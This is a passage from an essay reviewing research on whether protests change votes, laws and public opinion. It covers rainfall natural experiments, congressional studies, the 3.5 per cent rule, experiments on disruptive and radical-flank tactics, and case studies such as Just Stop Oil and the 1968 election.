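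Another concern is that neighbouring counties tend to have similar weather, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues ran a placebo test, replacing the rain of 15 April 2009 with the rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008. If the method is sound, very few of those days should predict the 2010 vote as well as the real one did. For the Republican vote, 9.1 per cent of them produced an effect at least as large in either direction, and 3.7 per cent did so in the expected direction. The result is probably not a fluke, but the evidence is weaker than the headline statistics suggest. When all the outcomes are taken together, only 2.9 per cent of the placebo days matched the real one, which is stronger evidence.

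### What a review of the natural experiments found

In *Do Protests Work*, Michael Dickens (2025) reviewed the Tea Party study and four other natural experiments, all American. He had donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests, and says he would prefer to find that protests work. But he is often critical of studies that support that conclusion.

Four of the five studies concerned peaceful protest, and all four found that it helped the cause. The fifth found that violent protests in the 1960s lost votes. The most important excluded study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios, concerned the 2020 protests. They used rain to estimate that each extra 1 per cent of a county's population who protested raised the Democratic vote share by 3.3 percentage points. They also ran nine placebo tests on other periods, and in six of them rain appeared to affect the election. Rain in the fortnight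 from 29 April, nearly a month before George Floyd died, had almost as large an effect as rain during the protests.

Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that this is partly because wet springs tend to precede wet summers, which makes April rain a proxy for June rain. Dickens accepts that this is possible but wasn't confident enough in the explanation to trust the result, and set the study aside. Together with Reny and Newman's finding, this leaves little solid evidence that local protests in 2020 changed local votes, whether or not the national movement did.

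The remaining studies have problems too. Felipe González and Magdalena Larreboure found that the 2017 Women's March raised voter turnout and the vote share of women candidates in 2018. But rain didn't predict how many people attended the march, so they used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. Dickens rates the study medium quality, partly because the extra complexity makes mistakes harder to see.

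Dickens could calculate a comparable effect on votes for two studies, one of the Tea Party and one of the Women's March. In the two combined, an extra 1 per cent of the population protesting raised the favoured side's vote share by about 12 points. Few protests draw close to 1 per cent of the population. Rain changed turnout at the Tea Party rallies by less than 0.1 per cent of the population, and a difference of that size implies a gain of about one point.

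Dickens also tested how much unpublished studies that found no effect might matter. For each of the two studies, he added an imaginary one that was equally precise and found no effect. The estimate fell from 12 points to 6.4 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He describes this test as deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the estimate depends on two papers, one of which reports slightly different versions of the same result on different pages.

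He is 90 per cent confident that protests work in some contexts, but unsure how far this generalises. The movements studied were all large, nationwide and American, and none had aims far outside ordinary politics. That confidence is reasonable for the claim that some peaceful protests have moved some votes, but too high for a prediction that the next march will move votes.

Dickens began his review as a check on a 2022 review by James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. Özden and Glover had strong confidence that protests can have significant short-term effects. They had medium confidence in shifts of 2 to 5 per cent in voting and up to 10 per cent in public opinion, and low confidence in long-term effects and in effects on policy and policymakers' beliefs. Dickens thought these ratings were defensible, though he found that Özden and Glover had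 sometimes treated correlations as causes and had taken the Klein Teeselink and Melios result at face value.

A reader commenting on *Protest Movements*, the group's post about its research, raises a more basic objection. The reader points out that if 1,000 studies tested something useless, about 50 would still look like successes at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same reader argues that surveys before and after a protest are prone to bias because people tend to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. The reader also asks which protests the review is meant to describe, since the group says it isn't interested in the typical one.

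### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which protests researchers choose to study. Black Lives Matter accounted for about 23 per cent of American protests between 2017 and 2022 and 13 per cent of the participants, but much of the recent American research is about it. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024) reviewed the economics literature in *Protests* and found that the United States is among the countries that economists study most relative to how much protest they have. Researchers are also more likely to write papers about movements that seem to have changed something, and journals are more likely to publish them.

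Gethin and Pons avoid much of this selection by reporting all their waves together. If 14 teams had each studied one wave, the paper on the Floyd protests would probably have become famous, and several of the others might never have been published. The earlier studies they list fit this suspicion. In six of them, including work on Spain's anti-austerity movement and the climate strikes, protests helped the party closest to the protesters. In others, protests lowered trust in institutions or set off a backlash. But selection can't explain everything, because the Tea Party study was carefully designed and its result was not obvious in advance.

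Studies of local effects can also mislead about national ones. A rain study measures how much better a party did in dry counties than in rainy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a movement's rallies win its party two points in the counties where they are held, but news coverage of them costs it three points everywhere. A rain study would correctly measure a two-point gain, even though the party ended up worse off in every county. If coverage instead won votes everywhere, the study would understate the party's national gain. So we can't get a national total by multiplying the 12 votes per protester by the number of protesters.

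The studies also cover different lengths of time. The 2010 election came a year and a half after the Tea Party rallies, while Gethin and Pons followed voting intentions for only a few months. Some effects take much longer to appear. Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy found that where it stayed dry on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, people supported environmental spending more in surveys from 1977 to 1993. The lasting effect was on people who had been of school age at the time, so a survey of adults in the summer of 1970 might have found no effect.

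Hungerman and Moorthy also found fewer birth defects in the 1980s in places that had been dry on Earth Day, and rain on other days didn't predict them. Dickens considers this strong evidence. The evidence for the steps between Earth Day and fewer birth defects is weaker, since only one of the five pollutants examined in the study, carbon monoxide, showed a clear change.

But waiting longer doesn't always reveal an effect. Gethin and Pons tracked some policy opinions for up to three years after four of their protest waves, including the 2017 Women's March and the March for Our Lives, and could rule out a change of more than one point. González and Larreboure's result for the same Women's March is consistent with this, because a march may affect who runs for office, how many people vote and whether they choose women without changing their views on policy.

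The Tea Party rallies also started a movement whose members kept meeting. Many recent movements formed quickly on social media, without stable leaders or organisations, and Gethin and Pons start from the concern that this makes them hard to sustain. Cantoni and colleagues found that the number of cities taking part in a protest movement falls by an average of 40 per cent within a week of its peak. They also note that researchers mostly study protests as single events.

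If protests change votes through organisation, a march followed by local meetings should shift more votes than an equally large march with no follow-up. The Tea Party evidence supports this, but it covers only one movement, whose members had a sympathetic party to vote for and an election coming. To test the idea, researchers would need to record what each of the 14 waves left behind in each county, such as groups, members and donations, and check whether votes shifted where those lasted.

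## Do protest and lobbying change laws?

Even if protest wins votes for a party, legislators still have to write and pass a bill, often against people who have spent years defending the existing rules. Gethin and Pons found that the protest waves they studied had minimal effects on legislation, except for the Floyd protests. Researchers who study a single movement have more often found that protest changes how legislators vote. The effects they report are mostly small, and in most of these studies the public mood that led people to protest could also have influenced the legislators.

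### Votes in Congress

Daniel Gillion, in *The Political Power of Protest* (2013), studied how the US federal government responded to protests by racial and ethnic minorities. Gillion argues that majorities can get their way through elections, so legislators need another way to learn what a minority wants and how urgently, and protest provides one. How much they learn depends on the event. Fifteen workers on strike over discrimination would hardly register, but ten thousand people marching on a state capital for several days would. Gillion therefore treated a protest as more salient if it lasted more than a day, drew more than 100 people, had a political organisation behind it, or involved police, arrests, injuries, property damage or deaths.

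According to the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of Gillion's book, which covers protests from the 1960s to the 1990s, every ten protests in a politician's district made the politician 1 per cent more likely to support a bill the protesters favoured. If that means one percentage point, ten protests in each of the 435 House districts would produce about four extra votes, enough to decide only a close bill. Protests elsewhere in the country seem to have mattered much less. In *Viewing Minority Protest from the Hill*, the book's chapter on Congress, Gillion uses Representative Maxine Waters's response to the 1992 Los Angeles riots to argue that members react to protests in their own districts, as one would expect if they were thinking about their own voters.

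The results do not prove that protest caused the votes. Districts with many civil rights protests probably also had more black voters and stronger local organisations, either of which could have influenced a representative's vote. Statistical controls can account only for the differences a researcher has measured. Controlling for a member's race or party would also hide part of protest's effect, because it would leave out how the protests of the 1960s changed the membership of Congress. Many of the black and Latino legislators who entered Congress in the early 1970s had come out of those protests.

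The study by Madestam and colleagues, which used rainfall to estimate the effect of the Tea Party rallies, has a better design, but the size of the rallies' effect on representatives is uncertain. The published estimate is about one extra conservative vote per member in 2010. In another version of the paper, the estimate is 7 to 11 points on the American Conservative Union's scale, or about two votes in a year.

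*Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause, 2020) argues that legislators have more reason to heed protesters who give up more to take part. Suppose, with invented figures, that a march costs a salaried professional the equivalent of $20 and an hourly paid cleaner $100 in lost wages, childcare and fares. People go only if the issue is worth more to them than that. A legislator who sees 1,000 cleaners marching therefore knows that the issue is worth at least $100 to each of them, but can be sure of only $20 for each of 1,000 professionals. If people will turn out to vote over the issue only when it is worth at least $50 to them, all the cleaners will vote but perhaps only some of the professionals, so the cleaners are the bigger threat to the legislator's seat.

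Gause tested the theory on votes in the three Congresses from 1991 to 1996, using *New York Times* reports of protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of people who protested than those of people who didn't. They were also more likely to support protesters from racial and ethnic minorities, low-income groups and grassroots groups than protesters with more resources.

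The newspaper didn't cover every protest, however, and a protest by poor people probably had to be unusually large or dramatic to get in. If so, Gause was comparing the most striking protests by poor groups with fairly ordinary ones by richer groups. The result also doesn't mean that Congress favours poor people overall, because only those who protest gain the advantage, and poor people find it harder to protest and may do so less often.

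### Gun laws after Parkland

In February 2018 a gunman killed 14 students and three staff at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Surviving students began a national campaign for gun control, which included the March for Our Lives. The march had no consistent effect on public opinion, but by May 15 states had passed at least 25 new gun safety laws between them, according to *Progress Since Parkland* (2018) by the gun-control group Giffords. The Economist concluded in *A year after the massacre of 14 high-school students, what has changed?* that campaigners had won many small successes but no big breakthrough.

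*Protest and State Policy Agendas* matched gun bills in all 50 states from 2017 to 2019 with monthly records of marches. States were more likely to advance and pass gun-control bills when people had marched for them, but gun-control marches did not discourage states from loosening their gun laws. Pro-gun marches did not help their own side and may even have set off a backlash among legislators. The evidence linking marches to new laws is weaker than the evidence linking them to bills advancing, because a later version of the paper, which follows the states by the week, reports only the movement of bills.

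Shootings can change legislation without marches. Researchers writing in The Fulcrum, an American news site, compared gun laws before and after mass shootings between 1990 and 2014, using more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. Legislatures considered about 15 per cent more firearm bills after a mass shooting in their state. Legislators everywhere had heard about the Parkland shooting, which helps the comparison between states. But people were probably angrier in some states than in others, and that anger would have led to both more marches and more willing legislators. Organisers also like to march when a vote is coming up, so a bill can prompt a march.

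The state study is still some of the best evidence that protest can affect laws without changing average opinion. Legislators may have learned that people who already favoured gun control now cared enough to act on it, which a survey of attitudes would miss.

### Police reform after George Floyd

The House of Representatives passed a police reform bill named after Floyd in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never passed it. Calhoun (2024) observes in *Speaking Truth to Power*, a student thesis on black politicians, that no substantive federal policy on police brutality followed, despite broad public support for the movement.

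States and cities did more. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) cites research in which cities with large, sustained and well-organised protests were more likely to restrict the use of force, ban no-knock warrants, set up civilian oversight or require implicit bias training. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,700 policing bills across the 50 states, in which nearly 80 per cent of police accountability bills passed in some states and fewer than 2 per cent in others. The commentary attributes the gap to organised advocacy, saying that reform advanced where groups kept lobbying between protests and stalled where they didn't.

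That explanation is plausible, but these figures don't establish it. According to the same commentary, it matters enormously which party controls a state's legislature, and states with strong reform groups often have sympathetic legislators. Pass rates are also a poor measure of how much changed. A state that passes four of five bills has a rate of 80 per cent, while one that passes three of 150 has a rate of 2 per cent but nearly as many new laws. A careful test would compare states with the same party in power and similar public opinion but different amounts of organising.

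Passing a law did not always change what the police did, either. Brookings reports that case studies of cities found pervasive gaps between the policies officials adopted and the ones they carried out. In UC San Diego's *Political scientist LaGina Gause probes the power of protest*, Gause also says that some legislators tried to address policing after the demonstrations, but that there is often a gap between wanting to deal with a problem and making meaningful improvements.

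### Does protest add anything to public opinion?

Protest might predict new laws only because both follow public opinion, which legislators can learn from polls. In 2002 the sociologists Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed a decade of articles on what political organisations achieve. They found that parties, interest groups and social movement organisations affected policy no more than about half the time. They also argued that protest's influence is probably moderate at best, and likely to shrink or disappear once researchers account for public opinion.

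Some researchers have found that legislators respond more to public opinion when people are also protesting. The sociologist Jon Agnone, who argued in a 2007 article that protest amplifies public opinion in this way, studied environmental laws in Congress. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports that each extra protest in a year went with about 2.2 per cent more pro-environment bills passing. At that rate, 20 protests would go with about 44 per cent more, or about two extra bills if five would have passed anyway. Party control and election timing mattered more. Bills were 75 per cent more likely to pass when Democrats controlled both houses, and more than 200 per cent more likely in an election year.

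Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020), in *The public, the protester, and the bill*, tested both ideas in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, using two to three decades of data for each. They sorted laws, protests and survey answers about the country's most important problem into 12 subjects, such as housing, health and defence. They then tested whether a subject's share of new laws rose after it had drawn a large share of public concern or protests.

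Public concern made a difference. If 10 percentage points more of the public named a subject as the top problem, its share of new laws rose by about 0.6 points the following year. In their model each year closes about a third of the remaining gap to a new long-run level, so concern that lasted would eventually raise the share by

0.64 ÷ 0.325 = 2 points

The same 10-point rise in a subject's share of protests was associated with a fall of 0.1 points in its share of laws, which is not statistically different from zero. The margin of error includes a gain of about 0.4 points, so a modest effect of protest is still possible.

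The results varied by subject. Protest about social welfare predicted more laws on social welfare. On housing, education and unemployment, protest strengthened the effect of public concern, as Agnone's theory predicts. Testing 12 subjects twice would produce about one false positive, so chance could explain any one of these four results but probably not all of them.

This doesn't prove that protest is useless. Bernardi and colleagues measured how many laws dealt with a subject, so a law that cuts benefits counts the same as one that raises them. Blocking a bill is one of the most common aims of protest, but a movement that succeeded would lower the subject's share of new laws and appear to have failed.

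The more serious problem is that protest may work by changing what the public cares about. If it does, a model that holds public concern constant will attribute the resulting laws to that concern and not to the protest. Gillion describes how police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and water hoses on young civil rights protesters in front of television cameras in May 1963. The share of Americans who thought racial issues should be the government's first priority rose from 8 per cent to 52 per cent within a year. President Kennedy, who had done little about race until then, proposed sweeping reforms, and Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964.

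Bernardi and colleagues accept that protest may work in two steps like this, but most protests aren't like Birmingham. Gethin and Pons found that the concern raised by a typical wave of protest fades within a few months, a short time compared with how long it takes to pass a law. For ordinary marches, the evidence therefore favours Burstein and Linton. Such marches add little unless the public already cares, and they seem to add most on subjects that affect people's daily lives, such as jobs and housing.

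### Lobbying and the advantage of doing nothing

Protesters usually compete with lobbyists, who are sometimes responding to the same event. The Stanford Daily's *Pro-gun groups spend big in elections after school shootings, researchers find* (2026) describes research on pro-gun groups' election spending after shootings. One of the researchers called the spending "policy insurance" against the risk that upset voters would turn to candidates who favour gun control.

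The most thorough study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors. They picked lobbyists at random from official disclosure records, with more active lobbyists more likely to be chosen, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. The resulting 98 issues were representative of what lobbyists do, and included many that newspapers never covered. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people on all sides and followed each issue for up to four years, from 1999 to 2002.

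On about 60 per cent of the issues that Baumgartner and co-authors studied, policy did not change. When it did, it tended to change a lot. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and co-authors did not conclude that money is powerless, because existing policy already reflects the bargains that powerful groups struck in the past, and those groups often need only to keep things as they are. Rich organisations also turned up on both sides of many issues, and a side with little money could have powerful allies in government.

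Judged against these results, a protest campaign that gets no new law in four years has done about as well as the typical Washington lobbying effort, so its failure is weak evidence that protesting was the wrong tactic. But the study includes only issues that someone was lobbying on. If a wealthy industry can keep a subject off the agenda altogether, the study will leave out that subject and understate the influence of money.

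In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared how well the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and 43 powerful interest groups predict policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

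The figures below are Gilens and Page's estimates of how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as one group's support goes from its lowest to its highest level, with the other two groups' views held constant.

| Whose support | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| People on middle incomes | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.56 |

When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income views alone, they estimated the link between those views and policy at 0.64. Middle-income people often got what they wanted, but mostly when affluent people wanted it too. Mass-membership interest groups, such as unions, had about half the influence of business groups.

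Critics have reanalysed the same data. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes and has to separate the effects of two very similar sets of preferences. Peter Enns argued the same year that this similarity keeps policy close to what middle-income people want. In 2017 J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two income groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent.

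The count makes the United States look much less like an oligarchy than the table does, though it treats a 51 to 49 split the same as an 80 to 20 one and may miss an advantage the rich have on issues they feel strongly about. The critics seem to be right about how often the rich win. But their count doesn't show that the average citizen has much independent influence, because when two groups nearly always agree, we can't tell from the data which one influenced policy.

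Bernardi and colleagues found that legislatures follow the public in choosing which subjects to deal with. Gilens and Page measured whether legislators do what people want, so both results can be true. For example, legislators could respond to public worry about health care by passing a health bill that insurers wrote.

Matsusaka (2025) found that when legislators' own ideology conflicted with what citizens wanted, they voted with their ideology 72 per cent of the time. Legislators in competitive districts or under heavy media attention were no more likely to side with citizens. If fear of losing the next election made legislators follow voters, those in close races should follow them most, so this result weakens the case for protest as an electoral threat. It also suggests that a movement may gain more by replacing legislators than by pressuring the current ones.

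### The 3.5 per cent rule

Many campaigners believe that protest wins once it reaches a certain size. According to the "3.5 per cent rule", no government has survived a campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part. The rule comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who popularised it in a 2013 talk. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had compiled a record of campaigns from 1900 to 2006 for their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns in that record succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

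The campaigns in the record were trying to bring down a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. A campaign's size is the number of people at its largest event, and it counts as successful if it achieves its main goal within about a year of its peak. So the rule concerns revolutions, and it leaves out supporters who stayed at home.

The 3.5 per cent rule is a rule of thumb, even for revolutions. In a 2020 paper with updated data, Chenoweth found that 16 of the 18 nonviolent campaigns that had mobilised more than 3.5 per cent of the population succeeded. The two failures were in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 99 per cent. Campaigns that peaked at between 1 and 3.5 per cent succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that the odds improve gradually rather than jumping at 3.5 per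 cent.

Changing an ordinary law is different from toppling an autocrat. Autocrats fall when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying them, and a very large crowd is likely to include those people's friends and relatives. But a bill can fail without anyone disobeying orders. In a democracy, 3.5 per cent of the population is a small minority of voters, and legislators can wait to see what the rest think. A movement that wants a law on guns, pensions or AI can win with far fewer people than that if the public supports it, or lose with far more.

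The 2020 protests illustrate this. Brookings gives an estimate of 26 million participants, nearly 8 per cent of Americans, yet Congress didn't reform the police. That number covers many separate events, and crowd counts for the first two weeks total only about 2 million, so probably no single day reached the threshold of about 12 million. But campaigners who treat the rule as a target for total participation would have expected a victory.

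Nonviolent campaigns have also been winning less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 per cent of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8 per cent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth suggested that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than mass strikes do, and that governments had become better at dividing and outlasting them.

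Butcher and Pinckney object that people join protests when victory looks near, and their objection also applies to the research behind the rule. In the Iranian revolution, the Shah's openness to reform suggested that protest might work, so the crowds grew until he fled in 1979.

Butcher and Pinckney acknowledge that their Friday study, in which extra protesters lowered the chance of a concession, isn't enough to reverse the rule. The estimate applies only to the extra people whom Friday prayers bring out, and only to mainly Muslim countries, since Fridays don't enlarge protests elsewhere. In their second dataset, they looked for concessions on the day of a protest and the three days after it. When they allowed a week, the effect was still negative but no longer statistically clear.

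Their measure of concessions is also broader than policy change, because it includes promises that governments never kept. In 2001, for instance, Algeria's president responded to large protests in a Berber region by promising a commission of inquiry into police violence and a place for the Berber language in the constitution. The two datasets also differ in what they count. In the spring of 2011, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, promised to lift a 48-year state of emergency. One dataset counts this as a concession, while the other lists only the release of several activists a month earlier, after a hunger strike.

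## Does disruption help a cause or turn people against it?

Few campaigns will ever bring out 3.5 per cent of a population, but a small group can get attention through disruption. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a march in London that drew at least a hundred times as many people as the largest protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and interrupted sports events. Just Stop Oil's actions still overshadowed the march in that month's newspapers, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026). But in the paper's 2023 survey, only 16 per cent of respondents had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil.

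Campaigners who want both attention and popularity face a dilemma. Officials and the public can easily ignore polite protest. Disruptive protest gets noticed and causes more trouble for officials, but it may lose the public's support.

How much a backlash matters depends on what people stop supporting. A driver stuck behind a blockade may come to hate the protesters but still support their demand, or may also turn against the demand and every group that makes it. Moderate groups with the same aim may also look more reasonable by comparison.

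### Experiments on extreme tactics

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants learned about protests by movements on the left and right, including animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns. The researchers varied how extreme the tactics were. They counted an action as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

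In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five, their dislike of the tactics also reduced their support for the cause itself, largely regardless of their politics or their earlier views on the issue. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and stopped identifying with them.

*Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, also asked activists about their own choices. They were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. So at least some activists expect to gain both attention and popularity, rather than knowingly giving up popularity for attention.

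Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical flank affects support for the rest of a movement. A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. In the first experiment, about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, and others that it blocked traffic and threw animal blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. The second experiment used the same design with about 1,650 people and climate groups. In the radical version, the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

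The table shows average scores. The two experiments used different scales.

| | First group peaceful | First group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support for the first group | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Animal rights: support for the second, moderate group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate: support for the second, moderate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the moderate group | 48.9 | 53.1 |

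The moderates' gain was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations. In the animal rights experiment, they gained about a quarter as much support as the radicals lost. When the animal rights group wanted to end all use of animal products, its own support fell by 1.9 points and, unlike with extreme tactics, the moderates' support did not clearly rise.

Unlike Feinberg and colleagues, Simpson and colleagues found no fall in support for wider aims such as climate policy. They accept that their design probably favours the moderates, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpens the contrast. In real campaigns, opponents also work hard to make the moderates look like the radicals' allies.

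Other experiments give mixed results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports that extreme tactics lowered support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme tactics caused larger losses, and a more moderate group gained nothing. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that a radical flank helped the moderates in a British experiment about university catering but only hurt the radicals in an American one about fracking. In studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, Nylund and colleagues found that extreme tactics put people off the activists but not the cause (*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, Anthropocene Magazine, 2025). An experiment by Bugden (2020), described in Özden's *How effective are protests?*, found that climate civil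 disobedience raised support slightly.

All of these experiments except Bugden's show that extreme tactics can make the people who use them less popular. The results differ on support for their demand and for moderate groups, where any effects seem to be smaller.

In notes titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Özden also objects more generally that experimenters show everyone a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people hear about a march and it wins over 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people. A blockade that reaches 20 million and wins over only 0.5 per cent gains 100,000. But if the blockade puts off 0.5 per cent, its wider reach loses the cause 100,000 supporters.

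The objection therefore works only if hearing about a disruptive protest is better for the cause than hearing about no protest. Comparing extreme tactics with milder ones can't settle that, but the preprint also included a control group, and support fell below that group's level. This counts against Özden, although the preprint measured only first reactions to a description of a protest.

### Just Stop Oil and the M25

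Surveys of real campaigns can pick up the effect of news coverage. For five days in November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign, then 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal article on the survey in 2024. Its main finding, as Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab describes it in Big Issue, was that people who were aware of the protest were more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

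In Social Change Lab's first report on the survey, support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. But a United Nations climate summit, COP27, took place at the same time and could have caused the rise. The researchers therefore compared individuals, and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if both figures are in scale points, the blockades account for

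0.21 × 0.09 = 0.02 points

of a total rise in support of 0.06 points. Most of an already small change would then have come from something else.

The protesters may not have caused even that share. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the summit. Social Change Lab replies that the same people should then also have become more supportive of climate policies, but the link between awareness and policy support was slightly negative and not statistically clear. That is a reasonable answer, but the survey also asked about the radical and moderate groups together, which could have sharpened the contrast between them, as it may have in the experiments.

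Berglund and colleagues followed Just Stop Oil throughout its three-year campaign to get the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. After a surge in coverage of the protests, the number of newspaper articles that mentioned oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. But when the researchers asked 250 people about the group that July, 83 per cent had heard of it and only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. Reporters had also become less interested in the activists' reasons. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, compared with 2 of 34 in June 2023.

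Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Support for a ban on new licences fell in the summer of 2023 but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the dip to the Conservative government, which was defending new licences and calling the Labour Party the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. Support changed most among Conservative voters, and hardly anyone knew that the protesters were demanding the ban.

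Labour had backed a ban on new oil and gas licences by mid-2023 and kept that policy after winning power in 2024. Just Stop Oil declared victory in March 2025 and ended its disruptive protests, but Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

Their unpopularity also hurt the protesters themselves. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, which police then used mainly against the group, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to four or five years in prison. In a 2023 survey by Berglund and colleagues that did not name any protesters, only 29 per cent of people favoured prison for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. But in a 2024 poll, a majority approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences.

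Disruption's effect on moderate groups may depend on the audience, and may not last. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, studied 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify attitudes to Fridays for Future, which organises authorised climate marches. They then tested how those attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads.

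For every ten articles on Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 per cent at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5 per cent at right-leaning ones. The gain on the left didn't build up over time. In the long run, left-leaning commenters warmed to Fridays for Future half as fast with coverage of Last Generation as with coverage of Fridays for Future itself. People who comment on news sites are unusually political, so the split is probably smaller among ordinary readers.

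### Violence and the 1968 election

The best-known evidence that tactics can change an election is the political scientist Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow argues that protesters influence distant voters mainly through the press, and that their tactics affect whether reporters write about rights or about riots. Violence of any kind attracts reporters. The *New York Times* gave a protest almost three times as much coverage when both police and protesters were violent as when neither was, according to Inkstick's *The power of protest part I*. But coverage tended to favour the protesters when only the police were violent. Civil rights leaders understood this, and chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers.

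Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that weren't. To see how white people voted, he focused on counties at least 90 per cent white. The Democratic vote share was about 1.6 points higher near nonviolent protests and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower near violent ones.

Wasow then studied the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. Counties near one of these protests gave the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, 1.6 to 1.8 points less than similar counties did. Because the counties might have differed in other ways, he also used rain as a natural experiment and estimated a loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few protests or none, did not predict the vote.

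To estimate the national effect, Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, moving about two points from Richard Nixon to Humphrey in each affected county. Humphrey won about 75 per cent of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained five states, including Illinois and Ohio, and finished with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

The finding that violence reduced Humphrey's vote is more secure than the claim that it lost him the presidency. The segregationist George Wallace was also running. A voter switching from Nixon to Humphrey narrows Nixon's lead by two votes, but one switching from Wallace narrows it by only one, so the simulation overstates Humphrey's gain if some of the voters he lost went to Wallace. The simulation also assumes that King was never killed, and his survival would have changed much else about 1968. The study's use of rain raises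 a separate concern, because Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 ways that weather might affect outcomes in such studies other than the one researchers intend. Wasow's checks on other April days partly address that concern, but the rain estimates are at least three times as large as those from the ordinary comparison, and it isn't clear why.

Robinson (2020), in *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?*, accepts Wasow's numbers but objects to treating Humphrey's election as the rioters' goal, since Humphrey had defended the Vietnam War and posed arm in arm with a segregationist governor. Robinson also argues that people grieving for King were not choosing a strategy, and that the riots may have won other things, such as the Fair Housing Act, which Congress passed a week after the assassination. This last point is fair under the strict definition of a policy outcome, though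 Wasow notes that the same legislation included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives.

Findings from the 1960s don't easily apply to later protests either. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the destruction then was far greater than anything recent. The 2020 protests, some of them violent, coincided with a fall in support for Donald Trump. Wasow's results also provide little evidence against disruption itself, because the sit-ins and the marches in Birmingham were very disruptive but fall on the nonviolent side of his comparison.

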